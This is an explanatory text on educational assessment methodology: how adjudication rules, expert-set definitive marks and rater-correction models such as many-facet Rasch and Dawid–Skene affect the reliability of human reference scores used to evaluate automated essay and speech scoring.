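$$\frac{3}{8}\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \frac{g\,\sigma_\varepsilon}{12}\sqrt{\frac{3}{\pi}} + \frac{g^2}{16}.$$

With the earlier estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0.4$ and a gap of two points, the rules compare as follows, treating ratings as continuous:

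| Resolved score | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Parity | 0.13 |
| Rater mean | 0.20 |
| Third rating alone | 0.40 |
| Tertium quid | 0.50 |

Tertium quid does worse than the third rating alone, even though it uses more ratings. The third rating usually falls between the original two, close to the true score, and tertium quid then pulls the result towards one of them. It also does worse than the rater mean whenever the original two ratings differ by more than about 0.9 of a rater's typical error. Here that threshold is less than 0.6 of a point.

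The calculation assumes that large gaps come from ordinary variation in judgement, but some come from slips, such as typing a 2 instead of a 5 or scoring the wrong essay. If slips cause most of the large gaps, one of the two ratings is probably worthless. Tertium quid has a good chance of dropping that rating, while parity would count it as a third of the score. A programme could find out which cause is more common by having several more people read a sample of the disputed essays. If a slip caused the gap, the new ratings will cluster around one of the originals.

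*The Computer as a Silent Partner* proposes using a machine's score as the second reading and calling in another human when it differs greatly from the first human's. A gap is more informative in that design, because without another reading the reported score would be a single human rating rather than an average. But the resulting scores would be a poor test of the same machine, because human ratings would be checked only when they disagreed with it.

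### The Pennsylvania study

Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, tested adjudication on essays from Pennsylvania's state assessment. More than 1,500 students each wrote four essays, and two separate teams of three scorers rated every essay on five domains from 1 to 4. Because each team had already given every essay a third rating, Hill could apply any adjudication rule afterward and see which essays' scores it would have changed. Hill tested accuracy by comparing the two teams, since two teams that both adjudicate should agree more closely with each other if adjudication removes error.

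Hill began with two extremes, either no adjudication or a third reading whenever the two raters disagreed on any domain. An essay's total score is the sum of two ratings on each of five domains, and the maximum is 40.

| | No adjudication | Third reading after any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Additional readings, as a share of papers | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' totals | 0.85 | 0.85 |
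| Average difference between the teams' totals | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Totals within two points of each other | 56% | 68% |
| Passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Most of the improvement from 56% to 68% was an artefact. Adjudication made nearly every domain score an even number, and totals that are all even are more likely to fall within two points of each other. When Hill rounded the unadjudicated totals up to even numbers, 64% were within two points. Hill concluded that the study did not support adjudication as a general process, since it cost a great deal and improved accuracy only slightly.

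So many extra readings may have achieved so little because of how the rule combined the ratings. A domain score is even when its two ratings match, so given the even numbers, the rule must usually have paired the third rating with a matching original and dropped the other. Under the classical model, averaging in a third rating on 79% of papers would have raised the 0.85 correlation between two-rater totals to about 0.88. The rule appears to have lost even this gain, which is small for so many extra readings.

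Hill then looked at essays near the pass mark, a total of 25 in this study. In this table, a rule that passes an essay "if either scorer passes it" uses no third reading.

| Rule for one essay | Papers reread | Failed by both teams | Passed by one team only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if both scorers pass it | 0% | 33% | 18% |
| Pass if either scorer passes it | 0% | 18% | 14% |
| Third scorer decides when the two split | 18% | 26% | 13% |
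| Reread totals of 21 to 24 and add the two highest scores | 19% | 18% | 12% |

The choice of rule affected the pass rate far more than it affected consistency. The average failure rate for one team, calculated by adding half of the split decisions to the essays that both teams failed, ranged from 42% under the strictest rule to 24% under the last. The lenient rules also have an advantage in the final column regardless of scoring quality, because two teams have fewer opportunities to disagree about failing essays when few essays fail.

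Having students write more essays reduced disagreement more than any of these rules. When Hill based the decision on three essays, with a pass mark of 75 out of 120, the teams disagreed about 9% of students without any adjudication. Four adjudication rules, which required rereading between 7% and 28% of papers, left the figure at 8% or 9%. Of 1,719 students, the teams disagreed about 146 under the most consistent rule and 150 under the least consistent.

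Hill thought the most efficient rule was to add up the scores on a student's three essays first and reread all three only if the total was between 71 and 74. This meant rereading only 7% of papers, and it worked as well as any other rule. It was impractical in 2001 because staff would have had to find three paper booklets for each student, but Hill noted that scoring from computer images would make it straightforward.

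### Agreement after adjudication

Adjudication also changes the apparent reliability of the raters. Suppose a third reader gives essay G a 4, and the programme replaces the 2 with it. The ten essays now have these agreement figures:

| | Before adjudication | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 60% |
| Agreement within one point | 90% | 100% |
| QWK | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Estimated error variance of one rating | 0.40 | 0.20 |

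Any agreement measure will now overstate how consistently the raters score, because the programme has removed their largest disagreement from the data. In this example, anyone who estimates rater error from the adjudicated pairs will get half the true figure.

*Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, a note on rating data, describes how such a rule can also change raters' behaviour. Programmes often retrain or dismiss raters who disagree with their partners too frequently, so raters have a reason to give the score they expect their partner to give. The resulting data contain no gaps of more than one point, partly because the rule replaces ratings and partly because raters avoid scores that might cause a disagreement. A rater who suspects that an essay deserves a 6 may give it a 5, which would still be within one point of a partner's 4.

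Johnson and colleagues (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four resolution methods using scores from an analytic rubric, a form of trait scoring. A national survey of testing agencies had found these methods to be common. Some methods were associated with higher reliability than others, but some of the increases may have been artificial. The choice of method could also change the percentage of papers that passed, as it did in Pennsylvania.

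Elosua Oliden (2022), in *Validity evidences for scoring procedures of a writing assessment task*, compared rater mean, parity and tertium quid on a writing task from a professional setting, first for all the essays and then for only those with discrepant ratings. Tertium quid did best on the reliability indicators but worse on *unidimensionality*, the extent to which the scores reflect a single underlying ability. Tertium quid keeps the two ratings that are closest together or nearly so, which makes the remaining ratings look consistent whether or not they are closer to the true score. Its weaker unidimensionality is a reason to doubt that its higher reliability means better measurement.

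Evaluators can't check any of this with a dataset that contains only resolved scores. They need the original ratings, including those that adjudication replaced, and a record of which essays had a third reading.

### Errors without a gap

Some researchers identify suspect scores with a statistical model instead of a gap between two ratings. They measure *person fit*, which is how closely a student's scores match those the model predicts from the student's estimated ability, the difficulty of the tasks and sometimes the severity of the raters. For example, a student who gets a 5 from a harsh rater and a 3 from a lenient one fits the model badly.

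In *Exploring the Impacts of Different Score Resolution Procedures on Person Fit* (2020), Wind and Walker compared four ways of handling rater disagreement in two writing assessments: tertium quid, parity, the testing programme's own rule and no resolution. Person fit differed substantially between methods, so the choice of method can affect which students' scores appear trustworthy.

Wind and Walker's *A Model-Data-Fit-Informed Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments* (2021) then used a simulation to compare two ways of choosing whose writing to reread. Simulated students answered multiple-choice questions and completed a writing task, and some had writing scores that departed from the expected pattern. Rereading when raters disagreed improved person fit, the match between a student's scores and the expected pattern, for only about a third of those students. Using person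 fit to choose whom to reread produced larger improvements. The comparison favours the person-fit method, though, because the study used the same kind of measure to select students and to judge the result.

In *When raters disagree, then what*, Myford and Wolfe (2002) found the same weakness in the April 1997 operational scoring of the Test of Spoken English, which sent discrepant ratings to a third rater. The procedure often missed other anomalous ratings. Two raters can agree with each other and still give a student a rating out of line with the student's other results. Myford and Wolfe recommended that the programme also check model fit before reporting any scores.

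Differences in severity can also go undetected, because a student who draws two harsh raters gets two low ratings that agree. In an earlier study of the same test, *Monitoring Sources of Variability Within the Test of Spoken English Assessment System* (2000), Myford and Wolfe calculated that correcting for severity would have moved two-thirds of examinees' scores by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

### Rereading only some students

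Some programmes that double-score only a sample of responses also adjudicate disagreements in that sample. Palermo objects that this treats students unequally. In Palermo's example, Casey and Leila write answers of similar quality. Casey's answer happens to be in the 20% that get a second reading. It receives a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's answer is read only once and keeps its score of 0.

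Casey gained from the second reading, but another student in the sample could lose a point if the first reader gave a 1 and the supervisor settled on 0. Unless the rule favours the higher rating, being in the sample doesn't raise a student's expected score. It does mean the score is checked more carefully, and Palermo argues that comparable treatment should include comparable care in scoring. Texas's rule for short answers creates this inequality among human-scored responses, because only a quarter of them get a second reading.

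Palermo suggests double-scoring and resolving every response, or adjusting all scores with a statistical model. A programme that can't do either could leave the sampled scores alone and use them only to measure agreement. It could also check raters with essays that experts have already scored, then rescore the work of those who do badly. When two ratings clearly indicate an error, such as when they differ by two points, Palermo would discard them and score the response again using the same procedure as for every other response.

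Sampling also causes a problem for evaluators. If some reference scores in a test set come from one reader and others from an expert, they differ in precision, so a single reliability figure won't describe them all.

Rereadings are also selective when people can request them. In Texas, a school district can pay to have humans rescore a response, and the agency waives the fee if the score changes, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Dallas sent back thousands of tests, and about a third received higher scores, the News-Journal reported in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Because the district chose which tests to send, that proportion doesn't show how often the original scores were too low overall. A judge found the result unpersuasive for another reason, writing that rescoring can show whether the engine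 and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

### Rereading near a pass mark

The case for selective rereading is stronger when a test leads to a pass-fail decision. Raters in the ten-essay example had a typical error of about 0.6. If errors follow a normal curve and the pass mark is 3.5, a student with a true score of 5 has less than a 1% chance of failing on one rating, so a second reading would almost never change the result. A student with a true score of 4 has a 21% chance of failing on one rating and a 13% chance on the average of two.

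*Targeted double scoring* uses this difference. Every response gets one rating, and only those rated within a set range around the pass mark get a second. *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders* (Miao, Sinharay and colleagues, 2023) examined the ranges used for a test that helps decide who can become a school leader. One method estimated the missing second ratings, and another weighed the consequences of wrong decisions. Both supported the existing ranges.

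This design partly answers Palermo's objection, because everyone with the same first rating is treated the same, instead of some being randomly chosen for a second reading. It still can't catch a first rating so wrong that it falls outside the range that triggers a second reading.

The programme must also count the second rating fairly. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* describes a British practice of rerating work just below the pass mark and awarding the higher of the two results. This leaves too few scores just below the mark and too many above it. Hill's rule of adding the two highest ratings also biases scores upward. If every essay had three independent ratings with normal errors, the average of the highest two would be about 0.4 standard deviations of the rating error above the true score. An evaluator who used such scores as the reference could wrongly find a perfectly accurate machine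 too harsh on essays near the pass mark, because only the human scores had been raised.

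## Reference scores set by experts

Besides having experts settle disagreements, many programmes have them score a small set of papers before the raters begin, and treat these scores as correct. The programmes use some of these papers as *benchmarks* for training, like New York's anchor papers, and mix others into the raters' ordinary work as a hidden test.

### How experts score papers in advance

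Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, describes how a committee set expert scores for a practice writing test in the US state of Georgia. Four experts who had helped to develop the test and its rubric independently scored about 175 essays from 1 to 5 on ideas, organisation, style and conventions. A score given by at least three of them became the expert score. They left out essays on which they split two against two, because these seemed to have features of both levels.

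Exam boards in England check the marking of GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at about 16 and 18, with hidden papers called *seeds*. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exams regulator Ofqual, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a mark for each. The board then mixes these answers at random into examiners' work. An examiner whose mark is very different from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the board may recheck their earlier marking.

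Exam boards call the agreed mark the *definitive mark*. The student who wrote the answer gets this mark, whatever marks other examiners give the answer. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira say in *Marking consistency metrics* that seeds usually make up about 5% of an examiner's work.

### Accuracy and agreement

Expert scores let a programme measure a rater's *accuracy* (closeness to the expert score) as well as *agreement* (closeness to other raters). A rater can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose three raters score five essays under New York's rule that caps an essay's score at 3 if it uses fewer than three sources. Essays P, R and T use two sources and mention a third in passing, which the experts don't count as use.

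| Essay | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| First rater | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Second rater | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Third rater | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first two raters agree with each other on every essay, but each matches the experts on only two of the five because both counted the passing mention. The third rater matches the experts on four essays but agrees with the other raters only on essay Q. A programme that monitored only agreement between raters would retrain the third rater, even though that rater's scores are closest to the experts'.

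Raczynski used expert scores to compare two kinds of training, randomly assigning 66 raters either to work through the benchmarks mostly alone or to discuss them as a group. The 62 raters who finished the study scored the same 50 essays. A score counted as accurate only if it matched the expert score exactly, because averaging the differences can hide errors. A rater who is a point too harsh on half the essays and a point too lenient on the rest has an average difference of zero.

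Raters were accurate about 71% of the time on ideas, 76% on organisation and 73% on style, and the kind of training made almost no difference to these overall figures. The experts' own disagreements mattered more. For raters who trained alone, Raczynski's model implies these accuracy rates:

| | All four experts agreed | One expert was a point away |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 79% | 63% |
| Organisation | 80% | 69% |
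| Style | 77% | 65% |

Some essays are harder to score, but the method also exaggerates raters' errors on them. If three experts gave an essay a 3 and the other gave it a 4, a rater who gives it a 4 counts as inaccurate despite agreeing with one of the experts.

Expert scores are expensive, so programmes would like to identify inaccurate raters without them. *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment* (Wind, 2012) compared methods that use expert scores with methods that don't, using 365 essays from Georgia's high-school writing test that 20 raters and an expert committee had scored. One method without expert scores was ordinary agreement among raters. Another measured how closely a rater's scores matched the predictions of a statistical model called the Rasch model, much as person fit does for a student's scores.

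Wind found that agreement and model fit gave comparable information about raters to direct measures of accuracy. This supports using them for routine monitoring, but both depend on the raters' own scores. If all the raters had counted passing mentions as use, they could have agreed and fitted the model well despite scoring inaccurately.

### Definitive marks in England

Rhead and colleagues used definitive marks to estimate how often students get the grade that senior examiners would have given them. Their 2018 report covers 16.4 million comparisons between two marks for the same answer, nearly all from seeds in the summer 2017 exams.

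For each question, they calculated the mean and variance of the differences between examiners' marks and definitive marks. They added these up across an exam paper, assuming errors on different questions are independent. They then used a normal curve to estimate the chance that a student's mark would stay within the boundaries of the definitive grade, and averaged this chance over the marks students got.

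A student's chance of getting the definitive grade depends on the width of the grades as well as on the marking. Suppose examiners' marks for a paper have no average bias and a standard deviation of 4 marks around the definitive mark. If a grade covers 10 marks, a student in the middle of it has a 79% chance of getting the definitive grade, and a student at its edge has about a 50% chance. If the grade covers 20 marks, the student in the middle has a 99% chance with the same marking.

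These are the average probabilities for single exam papers in some of the 19 subjects. They can be calculated from the thresholds, which Rhead and colleagues set at 0.05 below each subject's average.

| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 0.86 |
| Biology | 0.79 |
| French | 0.74 |
| Psychology | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.60 |
| Economics | 0.58 |
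| English literature | 0.51 |
| History | 0.51 |
| English language and literature | 0.45 |

Students are more likely to get the definitive grade for a whole qualification than for a single paper, because errors on different papers partly cancel. For qualifications, the probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. In every qualification, students had at least about a 95% chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it.

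A probability of 0.52 means that 48% of students would get a different grade from the one based on the definitive marks. The figures don't establish that up to 40% of grades were "wrong", as headlines described by Tes, an education magazine, suggested. Rhead and colleagues point out that more than one mark may be legitimate for some answers, but the boards record only one. They also note that when most examiners agree on a mark that differs from the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be wrong.

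These appear to be the latest figures by subject Ofqual has published. A commentator in FE News asked what the figures had been since 2017, when Ofqual told its board that it could "routinely create" them. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual still referred to its published research.

### Clear-cut papers in the test set

Experts tend to choose scripts that they can agree on, which makes both raters and machines look more accurate than they would on ordinary work. For *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts from each of 23 exam papers, without limiting the selection to clear cases. Where they could compare their results with those from seeds, the standard deviation of examiners' differences from the senior mark averaged 7.1% of the available marks, compared with 5.2% for seeds. They suggest that seeds are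 less ambiguous, but also that examiners in the study may have taken less care because no student's grade depended on it.

Loukina, Zechner and colleagues (2018), in *Using exemplar responses for training and evaluating automated speech scoring systems*, measured how reference scores set by experts affect a machine. They used recordings of up to a minute from an English test, scored from 1 to 4. One collection had 683,694 randomly chosen responses, most with a single rating. When two people had scored a response, their ratings correlated at 0.59. The other collection had 16,527 *exemplars*, which the programme used to train and monitor raters. For most of these, two raters had given the same score, and several experts had then reviewed it. The collection included only responses on which all the experts agreed.

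The researchers matched the two collections' score distributions, so a wider spread of scores could not explain a higher correlation. They then trained seven kinds of statistical model on each collection, and on a random sample about as large as the exemplar training set. The results for ordinary linear regression were typical:

| Training responses | Correlation with human scores, random test set | Correlation with expert-reviewed scores, exemplar test set |
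|---|---|---|
| 464,664 random | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 12,398 random | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 12,390 exemplars | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Changing the test set raised the correlation by about 0.14, whichever responses the machine was trained on. The choice of training set made little difference. With about 12,000 training responses of each kind, exemplars raised the correlation on the exemplar test set by 0.02 compared with random responses, but training on the full random collection worked just as well.

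This difference is expected if rating errors are unrelated to the features of the speech, because such errors largely cancel when a model learns from thousands of responses. In the test set, they move reference scores away from the machine's predictions and so lower the correlation. A developer with a large collection of ordinary ratings may therefore gain more from having experts score the test set than from having them rescore the training data.

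The exemplars had more reliable scores, but they were also typical, uncontroversial responses, and both differences could have contributed to the higher correlation of 0.79. The correlation therefore doesn't show how accurate the machine would be on ordinary responses if the rating errors were removed. To separate the two effects, the experts would have to rescore a random sample and keep the difficult responses in it.

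Loukina and colleagues also examined 80 of the machine's worst errors on the random test set. Inconsistent human scoring explained 25 of them. Many of the rest were real machine failures, such as high scores for fluent speech that made no sense, because the machine did not measure content.

They recommend testing on exemplars in addition to ordinary testing, because a mistake on a clear case is more worrying than one on a disputed case. The machine and the raters must then be compared on the same responses, since comparing the machine's 0.79 on exemplars with the raters' 0.59 on random responses would unfairly favor the machine.

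### The case for and against expert authority

The best argument for expert scores is that raters can all misread a rule in the same way, so someone outside the group has to say what the rule means. The people who wrote the rubric can settle whether a passing mention counts as using a source. They have less authority over whether an analysis is "emerging" or "appropriate", because the rubric leaves that to judgement and other qualified readers may draw the line elsewhere. (Whether experts are better at recognising good writing is a separate question.)

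Experts also make errors, and measuring raters' accuracy against expert scores counts those errors as the raters'. If the two sets of errors are independent, the mean squared difference between a rater and an expert is the sum of their error variances. For example, if the rater's error variance is 0.4, as in the ten-essay example, and the expert's is 0.2, the mean squared difference is 0.6, and a third of the rater's apparent inaccuracy comes from the expert's errors.

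Holmes and colleagues' results show how far one expert's marks can differ from a group's. On each paper, they treated the mark of the principal examiner, who is in charge of the marking, as definitive. This table shows how much more leniently the other examiners marked on average, with a minus sign where they were harsher. The exam boards' names are in brackets. AS levels are exams that students usually take halfway through A-level study.

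| Exam paper | Average difference from the principal examiner, as a share of available marks |
|---|---|
| History AS (OCR) | 11.2% |
| English literature AS (Pearson) | 9.5% |
| English literature GCSE (OCR) | 7.0% |
| English literature GCSE (Pearson) | −6.3% |
| Biology GCSE (OCR) | 2.0% |
| Mathematics GCSE (three boards) | −0.5% to 0.2% |

On the history paper, either the group was too lenient or the principal examiner was too harsh, and we can't tell which from the marks. Holmes and colleagues suggest that some principal examiners' standards may have drifted in the about eight months since the original marking. The design also favoured the principal examiners, who reviewed samples of the others' marks and could have an examiner's results excluded as problematic. On the Pearson AS paper, these exclusions removed four of the seven other examiners, and the remaining three still differed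 from the principal examiner by 9.5% on average.

Seniority made little difference among the other examiners. Team leaders, whom boards choose partly for the quality of their marking, differed from the principal examiner by an average of 6.6% of the available marks in either direction, and assistant examiners differed by 7.4%. Both groups were 2% more lenient than the principal examiner overall.

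A panel should be more reliable than one person, but how much more depends on whether its members score independently. The Cambridge Assessment article *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* notes that some definitive marks come from a single examiner, and says it is hard to believe that collaboration would make them less accurate. It may not make them much more accurate, though. Averaging four experts' independent scores leaves 25% of one expert's error variance. If discussion brings the correlation between their errors to 0.5, 62.5% remains. If everyone defers to the most senior person, the panel's score is as uncertain as that person's. The English boards keep no formal record of who set each definitive mark, so researchers can't tell how often this happens. Raczynski's experts avoided the problem by scoring independently.

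Even an independent panel is a small sample of the people who could have served on it. Suppose some qualified experts would give an essay a 4 and the rest a 3, and that a panel of four needs at least three matching scores, as in Georgia. Two separate panels drawn at random would then behave as follows:

| Share of experts who would give a 4 | Chance that a panel splits evenly | Chance that two panels disagree, if both set a score |
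|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1% |
| 75% | 21% | 12% |
| 60% | 35% | 40% |

Panels are therefore dependable on clear essays and much less so on borderline ones. Leaving out the essays on which a panel splits evenly removes only some of the borderline cases. To measure how often panels actually disagree, two panels would have to score the same essays independently, which neither Raczynski nor Holmes and colleagues arranged.

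The choice of panel can also change which machine looks better. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives an example with two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, where the true categories are known. One classifier scored better against the truth or a single rater, but the other scored better against a panel of three. Developers who plan to use expert scores to choose between systems could have a second panel score part of the test set and check that the same system still scores better.

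## Statistical models that correct for differences between raters

A plain average treats a 4 from a harsh rater the same as a 4 from a lenient one. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes shows how this affected two candidates in the writing section of TestDaF, a German language test. Two raters scored each candidate on three criteria, using a scale from 2 to 5. The first candidate had the two harshest of the 18 raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The second had two lenient raters and averaged 4.50, which rounds to level 5. After Eckes adjusted for severity, the averages were 4.84 and 4.12, which put the first candidate at level 5 and the second at level 4.

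All the raters had received extensive training, and the two harshest agreed well with each other. Generalizability theory can estimate how much error such differences add to scores overall. To correct an individual score, we need a model that estimates each rater's habits.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The most common of these is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the essay, the rater or the scoring criterion. For essay $i$, criterion $c$, rater $j$ and score $k$, the model is

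$$\ln\frac{P_{icjk}}{P_{icj(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \beta_c - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the essay gets a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the essay's *measure*, its position on whatever quality the raters are scoring. $\beta_c$ is the difficulty of the criterion, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is a threshold, the difficulty of getting from $k-1$ to $k$. All four are in *logits*, or log-odds units. Raising the rater's severity by one logit has the same effect as lowering the essay's measure by one logit. If raters give a single holistic score, the model has no $\beta_c$ term.

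Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4, with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2. When an essay's measure equals the rater's severity, the odds of a 2 over a 1 are $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1. The odds of a 3 over a 2 are even, and the odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 to 7.4. The probabilities of the four scores are therefore 6%, 44%, 44% and 6%, which gives an expected score of 2.5. The same calculation gives the expected score for other differences:

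| Essay's measure minus rater's severity | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.52 |
| 1.05 | 3.00 |
| 2.05 | 3.42 |

Suppose two essays each get two 3s. We know from the raters' scores on other essays that the first essay's raters both have a severity of 1 logit and the second's both have a severity of −1. The expected score is 3 when an essay's measure exceeds the rater's severity by 1.05 logits, so the first essay's measure is 2.05 and the second's is 0.05. An essay's *fair average* is the score we would expect from a rater of average severity, which the model sets at zero. The fair averages are 3.42 and 2.52, although both raw averages are 3. The first essay gains less than the second loses because the first is closer to the top of the scale.

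The correction doesn't make a score more precise. Winsteps' *Fair average*, a help page for the software that popularised the method, puts the standard error of a fair average at about the same size as that of the raw average. The TestDaF candidate whose average rose to 4.84 had a measure of 5.38 logits. Its standard error was as large as 0.81 because the measure still came from only six ratings.

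Correcting for differences between raters would have changed the level of 17.3% of the TestDaF candidates, moving 41 down and 12 up, even though raw and fair averages correlated at 0.96 across all candidates. Many of the others had one harsh rater and one lenient one, so the two raters' effects roughly cancelled.

### Rater identities and linked essays

To estimate severity, an analyst must know who gave each rating, and the raters must be linked by shared essays. Suppose raters A and B score half the essays, and C and D score the other half. If the second half gets lower scores, its essays may be weaker or its raters harsher. The analyst can't tell which, because adding the same constant to the measures of the second half's essays and to the severities of C and D leaves every difference $\theta_i - \alpha_j$, and so every predicted probability, unchanged. Collecting more ratings under the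 same plan would not separate the two explanations.

Raters can be linked indirectly. If A shares some essays with B, and B shares others with C, then A and C are on the same scale. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, linked judges in this way for an examination in preparing tissue samples. Each of 287 candidates had 15 pieces of work rated by three of the 15 judges, in varying combinations. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, but their adjusted measures were almost identical, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. A pass mark of 30 on the raw scores would have failed the first candidate and passed the second.

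Some programmes can't arrange any overlap between sittings because each has different students and raters. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, linked such groups with an automated scoring model. They trained it to predict essay measures in one group, applied it to the other group's essays, and used the mean and spread of its predictions to align the two scales.

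Uto and Aramaki tested this by splitting a real dataset in eight ways. These are the average errors in the second group's essay measures:

| Link between the groups | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Five students in common | 0.47 |
| Ten students in common | 0.37 |
| Scoring machine | 0.34 |

The method depends on the machine being equally lenient towards both groups. This was a safe assumption here because all the essays answered the same question and came from one collection.

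### Differences other than severity

The basic model assumes that raters differ only in severity, so it does not correct for raters who avoid extreme scores, as Jin and Eckes (2022) point out in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*. They use an extended model that replaces each threshold $\tau_k$ with $\omega_j\tau_k$. A large $\omega_j$ spreads out rater $j$'s thresholds, so a wider range of essays gets middle scores from that rater. In one of their earlier studies, this extension changed candidates' ranks in a writing test by about five places on average.

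The choice of model also matters, because a fair average from a poorly fitting model may correct for the wrong thing. The 38 raters in Uto and Aramaki's dataset were untrained people recruited online, and the basic model fitted their scores poorly. A version that also estimated each rater's consistency and thresholds fitted well.

### The hierarchical rater model

The many-facet model treats every rating as separate evidence about $\theta$, so it overstates the precision of its estimate when $\theta$ is meant to describe the student's ability rather than one essay. If 50 raters scored a single essay, the estimate of the student's ability would appear very precise, although the student might have done much better or worse on another task.

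The *hierarchical rater model*, which Richard Patz and colleagues published in 2002, adds a layer between the student and the ratings. The student's ability influences the *ideal category* of each essay, $\xi_i$, which is an unobserved score on the rating scale. Raters then report that category with some bias and noise:

$$P(X_{ij}=k \mid \xi_i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\left[k-(\xi_i+\phi_j)\right]^2}{2\psi_j^2}\right).$$

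Here $\phi_j$ is the rater's bias, which is negative for a harsh rater, and $\psi_j$ is the amount of noise. Suppose an essay's ideal category is 4 on a six-point scale, and a rater has a bias of −0.4 and noise of 0.6. That rater gives the essay a 4 about 53% of the time, a 3 about 40%, a 5 about 4% and a 2 about 2%.

Adding raters makes an essay's ideal category more certain, but it can't make the student's ability more certain than knowing that category exactly would. The model gives the probability of each ideal category given the ratings. For a reference score, an evaluator can use the most likely category or average over all the categories, weighted by probability.

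The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) includes this model among methods for correcting scores after marking. It warns that these methods are more complex than agreement statistics and need more empirical research.

### Dawid–Skene

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining the judgements of clinicians who disagreed about the same patients. It estimates the true categories and the raters' error rates together, without needing any known correct answers. Each rater's error rates form a table, in which $\pi^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ assigns category $k$ when the true category is $t$.

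The method begins with a rough guess at each true category, such as the majority vote. It estimates every rater's error rates as if those guesses were right, then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each true category:

$$P(T_i=t \mid \text{ratings}) \propto p_t \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{t\,x_{ij}},$$

where $p_t$ is the share of essays in category $t$ and $x_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gave. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

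Suppose half the essays in a set are true 3s and half are true 4s. The first rater is harsh, scoring 90% of the 3s correctly but giving a 3 to 40% of the 4s. The second rater is right 80% of the time on both. If the first rater gives an essay a 3 and the second gives it a 4, the weight for a true 3 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the weight for a true 4 is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. The essay has a 0.16 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 64% chance of being a true 4, because a 3 from a harsh rater is weak evidence of a true 3.

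Ordinary double scoring doesn't provide enough information to estimate these error rates. With two raters and two categories, there are five unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the share of essays in one category), but the paired ratings provide only three independent proportions. A third rater raises both numbers to seven.

Dawid–Skene also treats scores as unordered categories, so its estimate of how often a rater mistakes a 4 for a 5 doesn't draw on how often that rater mistakes a 3 for a 4. On a six-level scale, the model requires 30 separate error rates for each rater.

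| Model | Estimates per rater, six-level scale | When it suits essay scores |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch, basic form | 1 | Ordered scores, with few ratings per essay but well-linked raters |
| Hierarchical rater | 2 | Ordered scores, with several raters per essay and preferably several essays per student |
| Dawid–Skene | 30 | Pass-fail decisions or very short scales, with at least three ratings per essay and many essays per rater |

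*Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (2025) uses a related design, with the machine in the rater's place. The test taker's ability determines a human score, which the machine then reproduces with certain probabilities of error. The model describes the machine's mistakes but can't correct the human's, because it takes the human score as given.

### Rater errors in training data

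Random errors in training scores do less harm than systematic ones. A machine trained to minimise squared error learns, given enough data, the average rating of essays with the same features. If a rating is the true score $T$ plus a systematic shift $b$ and a random error $\varepsilon$, that average for features $f$ is

$$E[X \mid f] = E[T \mid f] + E[b \mid f].$$

Random error shrinks as ratings are averaged because its mean is zero. If 400 training essays have much the same features and each rating has a typical random error of 0.6, the average of their ratings has a typical random error of 0.03. But if the raters were half a point too harsh on essays of this kind, the average would still be half a point too low, however many essays the developer added.

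Severity can act like either kind of error. When many raters score randomly assigned essays, their differences in severity mostly cancel. With only four raters, whose severities typically vary by 0.5, a shift of about 0.25 is likely to remain. If one harsh rater scores all the essays from one school, the machine may learn to penalise features common in that school's writing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) make a similar distinction in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. They argue that in the large pools of trained raters that testing companies use, noisy raters lower reliability without shifting scores in a particular direction. A few unusual raters can matter much more in the small temporary pools common in AI development.

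Random error still matters when training data are scarce, but Loukina and colleagues found that cleaner training scores made little difference with the large collection of speech recordings described earlier. By contrast, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) found in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* that a machine may reproduce rater effects present in its training ratings, such as severity and avoidance of extreme scores.

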